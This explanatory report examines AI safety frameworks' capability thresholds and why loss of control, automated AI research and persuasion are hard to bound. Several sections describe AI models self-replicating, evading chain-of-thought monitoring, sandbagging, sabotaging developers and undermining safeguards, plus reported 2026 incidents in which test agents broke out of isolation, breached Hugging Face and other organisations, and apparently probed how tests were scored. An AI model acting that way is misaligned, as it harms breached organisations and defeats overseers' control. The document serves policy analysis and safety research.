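# Setting thresholds for AI autonomy, AI research acceleration and other diffuse risks

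## What is a capability threshold, and how is it supposed to work?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards, more scrutiny or a halt. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in 2023. Most large AI companies now have a safety framework, a public policy that lists their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since begun to require such frameworks.

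The thresholds concern harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For some harms of that size, such as a biological attack by an amateur, it is fairly easy to name the AI capability that would enable them. This is harder for loss of control over AI systems, automated AI research and mass persuasion.

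### The if-then scheme

Strict safeguards are expensive, and most models do not need them, but a company that waits for the first disaster before building any will be too late. A conditional promise is meant to address both problems by requiring safeguards Y if a model has ability X. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, credits the idea to several sources, including METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the policy writer Holden Karnofsky and the UK government. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through an example of how to contain the spread of weapons expertise without putting costly requirements on models that pose no such risk. The first step is to choose a "tripwire capability".

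In outline, the scheme has five steps.

1. The developer names a harm and describes how it could come about: who would cause it, by what means, and what stops them today. This description is called a threat model.
2. The developer names the AI ability that would remove the obstacle. That ability, put into words, is the threshold.
3. Staff and outside experts test models for the ability, usually before release and sometimes during training.
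4. The company makes a determination, a formal finding that the model has or has not reached the threshold.
5. If the model has reached it, the company applies the safeguards it has tied to that threshold, or holds the model back until they are ready.

Before the first step, OpenAI selects capabilities for its closest attention, and a capability qualifies only if its risk meets five conditions. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, and tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The threat model must be plausible at the stated severity. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

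OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each capability that passes. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, so safeguards are required during development as well. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

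### A worked case: the novice and the known weapon

The scheme best fits the case of an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon that experts already know how to make. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known agent. One obstacle is skill, since an amateur has no experienced adviser to consult when the laboratory work goes wrong. The worrying capability is therefore a model's ability to fill in for such an adviser.

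A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Known" excludes newly designed agents, which OpenAI covers with a separate Critical threshold. "Counterfactual" means that the baseline is a person with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so repeating what a search engine could already find does not count.

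Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a very similar person in mind. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. (The mention of deployment is a small difference from OpenAI, whose wording stops at creating the threat.)

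For the testing step, OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists write questions for each stage, including some about how to fix failed laboratory procedures. Other tests check whether the model can operate relevant tools by itself, for example to order materials online. OpenAI sets pass marks for the automated tests beforehand and treats a pass as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. For firmer evidence, the company can commission slower work: attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, studies in a real laboratory, or assessments by outside evaluators.

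The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, in a document called a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. It weighs all the evidence, including how trustworthy the tests are, rather than relying on a score alone. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

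Developers then put safeguards in place. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor use for people who get around the refusals. They also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who holds them can undo the refusal training, as the Carnegie Endowment essay points out. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and lets trusted users apply for exemptions from them. It also pays outsiders to report ways of defeating its protections. The company calls this package ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and first switched it on in May 2025, according to its announcement of the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

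### The vocabulary of testing

The biological threshold measures uplift, which is how much more people get done, or how much faster they work, with an AI system than without it. The direct way to measure uplift is to give two groups the same task, one with the system and one without, and compare the results. For weapons-related skills, this requires slow and expensive laboratory work, so developers rely heavily on question sets as a substitute. Any uplift figure also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

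Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. It matters because a model can score low on a task it is able to do. It may have refused to answer, or the testers may have prompted it badly, and a determined attacker would get past both obstacles. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that rarely refuse on safety grounds, at their most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in stages). It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world, since people keep finding better methods after the test is over. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) had already committed to testing the "worst known case", including models with extra training for the particular misuse.

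Elicitation can fall short for mundane reasons. In a review of its first year under the policy, posted on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step before answering. The company judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities to be low, and began to track such gaps.

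A rule-out is a determination that a model has not reached a threshold, together with the supporting evidence. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were working. The simplest evidence for a rule-out is that the model fails at basic tasks. For example, a model that cannot answer questions any competent adviser could answer is not going to replace the adviser.

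Passing the same test is less informative. It removes one argument that the model is safe, but the model may still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. In cases like this, the company has applied the safeguards as a precaution.

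"Cannot rule out" and "has reached" are separate findings, and OpenAI made both about the same model in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed the model met the threshold.

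Measurements also differ in when they change. People expect a leading indicator to change before a model reaches the threshold, while a lagging indicator changes only after the effect has happened. In the biological case, a rising score on laboratory troubleshooting questions would be a leading indicator. A rise in the number of attacks would be a lagging indicator, so it couldn't help prevent the first attack. The distinction also applies to measures of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows models improving faster, researchers have already done the work that produced those models.

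### Who writes the thresholds

Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. (The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in the company's decisions.) Google DeepMind then published its Frontier Safety Framework. METR compared these three detailed policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024). All three companies described threats including biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that copy themselves and automated AI research, and promised to assess whether their models were approaching dangerous levels of ability. A later edition of METR's comparison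 listed twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, it has kept two lists of safeguards for each threshold, one it plans to follow itself and one it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the industry-wide list unilaterally. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

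Governments have since started to require frontier developers, those building the most capable models, to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic names three such measures: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) responded with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own decisions.

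OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed thresholds common to the industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article of 1 December. Under these shared standards, companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit. Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

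### Three diffuse risks

A diffuse risk is one whose harm can arise in many ways or build up over time, with no single pathway to test. The main examples are loss of control, automated AI research and mass persuasion.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, the system might copy itself to outside computers or secretly sabotage its work inside the company that built it.

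Automated AI research means that AI systems take over the work of the scientists and engineers who develop AI. The main worry is that this could speed up AI development. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, and new dangers could appear faster than people can find and deal with them.

Mass persuasion is the use of AI-written content or AI conversation to change what very many people believe or do. The low cost of persuading people with AI is as much a concern as the model's skill at it. OpenAI observed in 2023 that strong persuasion usually takes a great deal of human effort, and that a model could make it almost free.

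Developers have written thresholds for all three, and at least one company has announced that it crossed one. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had determined that its threshold for automated AI research was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

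## Why do loss of control, automated research and mass persuasion resist a clear line?

A threshold suits the risk of a novice building a known weapon because nearly all the agents and methods an attacker could choose require laboratory skill, so testers can concentrate on whether a model supplies it. Diffuse risks lack a shared bottleneck like this, which is one of five obstacles to drawing a clear line. Some of the five do not apply to automated research, but most apply to mass persuasion.

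Some of the thinking behind these obstacles is older than the thresholds. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse, where someone does harm with a system, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. The paper proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Its example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher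 Rohin Shah described a structural failure more briefly, as one in which no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

Structural risks fit the if-then scheme poorly because its threat models begin with who would cause the harm, and there may be no such actor.

### Many pathways

A model that cannot copy itself to outside computers might still sabotage its developer's research, so loss of control needs more than one test. Other routes to loss of control involve no disobedience by the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one in which useful AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. No laboratory test of a model covers that route. Society would have to manage much of this risk through how it adopts AI and provides for people.

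Mass persuasion also takes several forms. It could mean a campaign to swing an election, personalised propaganda, or a flood of forgeries that makes people stop trusting genuine records. A model's score for changing people's minds in one conversation is weak evidence about the risk from forgeries.

Automating AI research is a fairly narrow ability, since it amounts to doing the work of AI researchers, and testers can give a model samples of that work. But once a model has the ability, there are many pathways to harm, because faster AI progress could bring many other dangers sooner, including those that have their own thresholds.

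### No moment of crossing

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

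Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulated media, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have weakened society. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and distrust hinders a common response. A company could have written a threshold for the cyberattack, but a healthier society might have survived the same attack. If so, the more important line to draw was at the loss of resilience, which no event marked.

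In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without a jump in AI abilities or a coordinated grab for power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, and so does people's leverage to restore it. The losses also worsen each other, because companies can turn economic power into influence over politics and culture. In the milder version of the scenario, people's influence shrinks while the usual indicators look good, with GDP growing and crime falling.

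Automated research also builds up by degrees. A company in which AI does a tenth of the research may look much like one in which it does an eighth, so someone has to choose where to draw the line. Loss of control is a mixed case because it could be an escape on a particular date or a gradual loss of influence. Mass persuasion may consist of millions of small manipulations, with no single event large enough to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include those of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident".

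Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track such a process by arguing that its complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. Separate bodies would watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She suggests basing critical thresholds on risk assessment, historical trends and expert consensus, and updating them regularly. However, she leaves evaluating those thresholds to other work and lists the choice of early warning signals as an open question. This is still a research programme that a company could not use to decide whether to release a model. There is also some doubt about how far the process would run. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share. If progress stalled, some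 of the accumulation might stall too.

Harm that accumulates gradually can still have a clear threshold. Kasirzadeh compares her hypothesis to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large effect. Governments have still agreed on temperature limits, which was possible because scientists can compare current temperatures with known past ones. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many social systems have no external reference point of this kind. They propose substitutes, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular content created by people, but they don't specify what level of any of these would be critical.

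### The danger belongs to a whole system

A developer usually decides whether a single model crosses a threshold, but the speed of AI research also depends on how many copies of the model the company can run, how much computing power is left for experiments, and what the human staff do. The same model might greatly speed up research at one laboratory but make little difference at another that is short of chips. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement refers to a model's "impact" on OpenAI's own researchers, which nobody can measure by examining the model alone.

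Loss of control depends on the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor and reverse. A company could widen that gap without building a new model, by giving an existing one more access or monitoring it less. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which society drifts away from human interests even though each AI system follows its instructions correctly. Testing the systems individually would not reveal the problem in that case.

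For persuasion, reach may matter more than skill. A mildly persuasive model that talks to hundreds of millions of people every day could have more effect than a highly persuasive one with few users. OpenAI accepts a version of this point. It believes measures such as monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model before release.

A threshold also binds only the company that adopts it, so competitors could carry on after that company stops. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. OpenAI's framework covers a related case, in which a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own requirements if it announces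 the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remains more protective than the rival.

### The dangerous ability is the product

Few customers need help with growing a pathogen, so a company can block such requests without affecting many of them. AI research has no similar subset of requests to block. Developers sell models that can design experiments, fix code and work unattended for long periods, and they use the same abilities themselves. OpenAI's safeguards reflect this difference. The company requires protections against misuse before it releases a model at the High level for biology, but only security controls at the High level for self-improvement.

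The autonomy that would make a model hard to control also makes it useful as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Persuasion is part of teaching, selling and medical advice, and a model that can persuade patients to take their medicine could also persuade voters to believe a lie.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the same capabilities it tracks for risk, and takes this as a reason to invest early in measurement and safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, and people to try harder to get around a restriction the more value it sacrifices. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that assists people from AI that displaces their influence.

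If the dangerous level of ability is also the profitable one, whoever decides whether a model has reached it will be under pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe such pressure at Uber before one of its self-driving cars was involved in a fatal crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

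### No past case to calibrate on

Tests for known biological weapons can draw on established procedures and existing expertise. But nobody has seen an AI system take over AI research, so there is no record of the test scores that come just before it happens.

History is also a poor guide to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues grant that states and economies have treated people appallingly, but argue that all of them still depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. We have never seen a society without that dependence. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. If she is right, past collapses may be misleading, which leaves even less evidence for calibrating thresholds.

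Loss of control now has a partial precedent. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. But the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use. It also does little to show how capable a model would have to be before people could no longer regain control.

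Persuasion has the opposite problem, because it has many precedents. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of efforts to influence public policy and attitudes. People already do so much persuasion that it is hard to isolate what AI adds.

### The risks against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's five conditions for its closest attention bring several of these obstacles together.

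| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Difficulty for diffuse risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway | Many partial pathways, perhaps none sufficient alone |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the risk | Tests examine a model, while the harm also depends on reach and oversight |
| Severe | Harm on the stated scale | Each step is small, and lost influence is hard to count in deaths or dollars |
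| Net new | An outcome out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Propaganda is old, so the case rests on scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm beyond remedy | Slow harm may look remediable until it no longer is |

The last criterion is especially awkward for gradual harms, because people have the best chance of reversing them early on, before they qualify. The "net new" criterion also makes thresholds harder to calibrate, since a harm that nobody could cause before is unlikely to have left a record.

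OpenAI reached a different result for each of the three risks. It tracks AI self-improvement, which it calls a distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. It does not call the risk measurable in that explanation, although it does have tests for the ability. It put autonomous replication, one route to loss of control, in a lower tier of "research categories" because the threat models were not mature enough. It decided persuasion did not fit the criteria.

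OpenAI also puts nuclear weapons in the research tier. The harm they could cause is clear, but much of the expertise is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk. A risk can therefore be left off the tracked list because of the limits of testing as well as the nature of the danger.

### Biology and cybersecurity are fuzzy too

Even the thresholds for tracked risks are imprecise. OpenAI's biological threshold depends on what counts as "meaningful" assistance and a "basic" technical background. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI does not quantify these terms. At its first assessment of Astra, OpenAI could not determine whether the model had crossed a threshold. It has treated other models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could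 not rule out that they were.

Several of these obstacles also apply to cyber and biological risks, so the difference between those risks and the diffuse ones is one of degree. Cybersecurity skills help defenders as well as attackers, and the damage from an attack depends on the state of the defences. Developers also have no past AI-assisted epidemic to calibrate thresholds on.

Measurement can settle disagreements about some risks better than others. Two experts who dispute whether a model helps novices can agree to run an uplift trial, and they can test a model's hacking ability against well-defended systems. For automated research, a company can at least measure how quickly work gets done, though agreeing on a baseline may be hard. Experiments on persuasion can detect a change in one person's opinion, but they reveal much less about how a hundred million conversations affect an electorate.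 With gradual disempowerment, two observers could accept the same figures for economic growth and for AI's share of decisions, and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

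## How have developers drawn lines for autonomy and loss of control?

Developers first tried to make loss of control testable by reducing it to a model's ability to leave its developer's computers and keep itself running elsewhere. Several have since moved to thresholds based on deception, access and oversight, which relate more directly to loss of control but are harder to measure.

### Replication as the first yardstick

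Megan Kinniment and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to the problems it meets outside the laboratory. The team, now part of METR, built four simple agents from existing models and gave them twelve tasks, each related to something an escaped model would need to do. The agents finished only the easiest tasks, but the team warned that such tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

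Anthropic's first policy made replication a threshold that would have triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI placed replication at the top of a broader scale for "model autonomy". It reasoned that autonomy would let people misuse models on a large scale in ways that adapt and evade shutdown, and that a model would need autonomy before it could escape or improve itself.

| Level in OpenAI's 2023 framework | What would put a model there |
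|---|---|
| Low | It takes single actions on explicit instruction |
| Medium | It completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented cloud server, or it does well-specified coding tasks on a toy project |
| High | It does open-ended machine learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | It survives and replicates at a profit with minimal instruction, or copies itself out past current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

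OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that still scored Critical.

OpenAI's scale combined two dangers, automating AI research and hiding on rented servers. A model could have one ability without the other, and either would have made it Critical. The High level described only research, so the scale had no warning level for replication between renting a server and surviving in the wild. OpenAI called the levels speculative.

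### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a more detailed test called *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying them onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families covering these parts and tested five leading models on them.

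Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, and on that measure Claude scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The team concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication yet, but that they were improving fast and might soon be able to self-replicate, especially with human help.

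These scores are hard to convert into a threshold. If a model needs to get through all four parts in a row and has an even, independent chance at each, it will succeed about once in sixteen tries. A single attempt would then probably fail, but if thousands of copies of the model tried, many would probably succeed. However, the scores don't show whether the chances are independent, and one identity check that the model never passes would stop every copy.

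AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% for models from 2023 to about 60% for models from 2025. AISI still thought these models were unlikely to complete every step of self-replication in real conditions, where providers and police would be trying to stop them.

### What replication would have to achieve

A model that copies itself to one rented server has done little damage. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an essay for METR, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) describe what else would have to happen before large-scale harm resulted. First, the weights would have to get beyond anyone's control, through theft, a leak, open release or the model's own escape. Agents running on those weights would then have to earn or steal enough money to pay for computing power, and survive attempts to shut them down. Finally, their population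 would have to grow large enough to cause that harm.

The essay found no decisive barrier to that growth, but the steps it describes show why the ability to replicate is an awkward basis for a threshold. The agents would compete for money and chips with people who have their own AI systems, so their success would depend on the economy and the police as well as on the model. A laboratory can test whether an agent can set up a copy of itself, but it is hard to test whether ten thousand copies could earn enough to keep running.

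Anthropic withdrew its replication threshold in October 2024, shortly before METR published the essay. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed replication at the levels it first considered called for ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to its research tier in 2025 and made the definition stricter. To meet it, a model would have to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, fund its own growth and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using the abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as hacking.

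That last condition excludes some of the most likely cases. A model that escapes would probably do so by hacking, and OpenAI would then count the danger under cybersecurity. This avoids double counting, but it means very few cases could qualify as replication alone.

### The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic adopted a checkpoint in place of replication. A model reaches it by completing a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching a checkpoint leads to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards but, unlike reaching a threshold, does not automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

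Task length is much easier to measure than how well an escaped model would fare. Testers can time experts on a set of tasks, give the model the same tasks, and count how many it completes. But the choice of tasks was unsettled from the start. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests before updating the policy that specified them. It believed the new tasks better tested for the same two-to-eight-hour standard.

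More seriously, task length is a poor measure of danger. A model that can work alone for an afternoon has more opportunity to do damage than one that needs help every ten minutes, but whether it does any depends on its behaviour, what it can access and who is monitoring it. A task-length threshold that every commercially useful agent crosses cannot separate the dangerous agents from the rest.

Anthropic's view of the danger was also changing. By May 2025 it had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. When it revised its security rules that month, it explained that the threats behind this threshold mostly involved a model sabotaging the company from within, rather than someone stealing its weights. This kind of sabotage doesn't require the model to leave the company's computers.

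Under that version of the policy, Anthropic had to make a full argument about misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, only when a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports would in effect serve as the argument required at AI R&D-4, even for models that had not crossed that threshold.

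### Anthropic's present line

The third version of Anthropic's policy, released later that month, gives misalignment a threshold of its own, under the heading "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". As of version 3.4, in force since July 2026, it covers AI systems that meet three conditions:

- People rely on them heavily.
- They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
- They have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge".

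Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The wording covers both sabotage that comes from a goal the model developed by itself and sabotage that someone deliberately directed the system to carry out.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used heavily inside large AI companies. Such a system could influence how its successors are trained and released, and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. The threshold might later apply to systems used in government.

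A company could therefore cross this line just by letting an existing model approve code changes, and Anthropic's table reflects this with a column for a "capability or usage threshold". Including usage improves on the replication threshold, which treated the danger as a property of the model alone. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has crossed the line unless they know how it uses its models.

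The threshold is quite low. It requires only a moderate capacity for subterfuge and a plausible risk of sabotage, so a company could cross it before any model has misbehaved. Anthropic seems to intend this. When the risk is only plausible, it accepts a fairly simple safety argument based on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need more support, including limits on what models can change, internal monitoring, tests showing that a model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive.

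That is Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The key words, "highly", "extensive", "moderate" and "plausible", are not defined numerically, so two careful reviewers with the same facts could disagree about when the threshold was crossed. Still, a company where AI systems write and check much of the code would find it hard to argue that the question of whether it had crossed the threshold had not come up.

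### Google DeepMind and the ability to evade oversight

Google DeepMind bases its line on what it calls instrumental reasoning, which here means working out how to get around the people in charge. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has two levels, both defined by situational awareness (a model's grasp of where and how it is running) and stealth.

A model reaches the first level if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company proposes to respond by automatically monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A model reaches the second level when Google DeepMind cannot rule out the same outcome even with that monitoring. The company was researching safeguards for that level but had not settled on one.

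Both definitions place the burden of proof on the developer, because a model crosses the threshold when the developer no longer has evidence that people would stay in control. Tests can provide such evidence. Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning levels of either in the models they tried. They reasoned that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be capable of serious scheming.

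This works only while models fail the tests. Once a model passes, the developer has to show that its monitoring would catch a model that can evade simpler checks. The reasoning would also be unsound if a model deliberately underperformed, since its failure would look like a lack of ability.

### OpenAI's research categories and tiers

OpenAI's approach has more parts. In 2025 it separated "long-range autonomy" from its old autonomy scale and made it a research category, alongside replication. The company defines it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. Two more research categories cover sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards, for example by planting flaws in the code that enforces them.

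OpenAI sets no capability thresholds for long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, sandbagging or replication, but it lists possible responses to each. If a model is High or Critical in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI can respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on its safeguards against misalignment, and to an ability to undermine safeguards by requiring that the case for safety hold up despite that ability. For sandbagging, the company can find a better way to draw out the model's true performance or assume a cautious upper limit. For replication, the listed response is to make it a tracked category.

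OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted. A Tier 2 model has broadly the same impact as an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade several detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control.

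A model reaches Tier 2 only if it is both highly skilled and hard to monitor. A model that works as well as an expert but reasons openly, where monitors can read it, is too skilled for Tier 1 and too easy to monitor for Tier 2. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially.

Microsoft keeps the two ideas apart. Its framework of February 2026 has one threshold for advanced autonomy and another for loss of control.

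### xAI's number

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose a figure. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model is acceptable for release, as far as loss of control is concerned, if its rate of dishonesty is below one in two on a test called MASK. The test first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then puts it under pressure to say otherwise. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's own stated belief, so honest mistakes do not affect the score.

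A model crosses xAI's threshold if it lies at least 50% of the time on a test that puts it under pressure. Anyone with access to the model and the test questions could check whether it has crossed the threshold, which is not true of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's wording. But a model that lies 49% of the time is acceptable, and the 50% cutoff is hard to connect to any account of how people would lose control. Lying in a test conversation also differs from sabotaging code or escaping from an isolated computer, and a capable model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

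xAI's criterion measures a tendency, whereas the replication tests measured an ability. Both matter, since a model has to be able and inclined to do harm by itself. Abilities usually persist from one setting to the next, however, while tendencies can change with the instructions a model receives or the pressure it is under. This makes a low score for dishonesty a weaker assurance than a clear failure to do the task.

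### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. Fortune (2026) reports that a model OpenAI had not released or publicly named also played a key role, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

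Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

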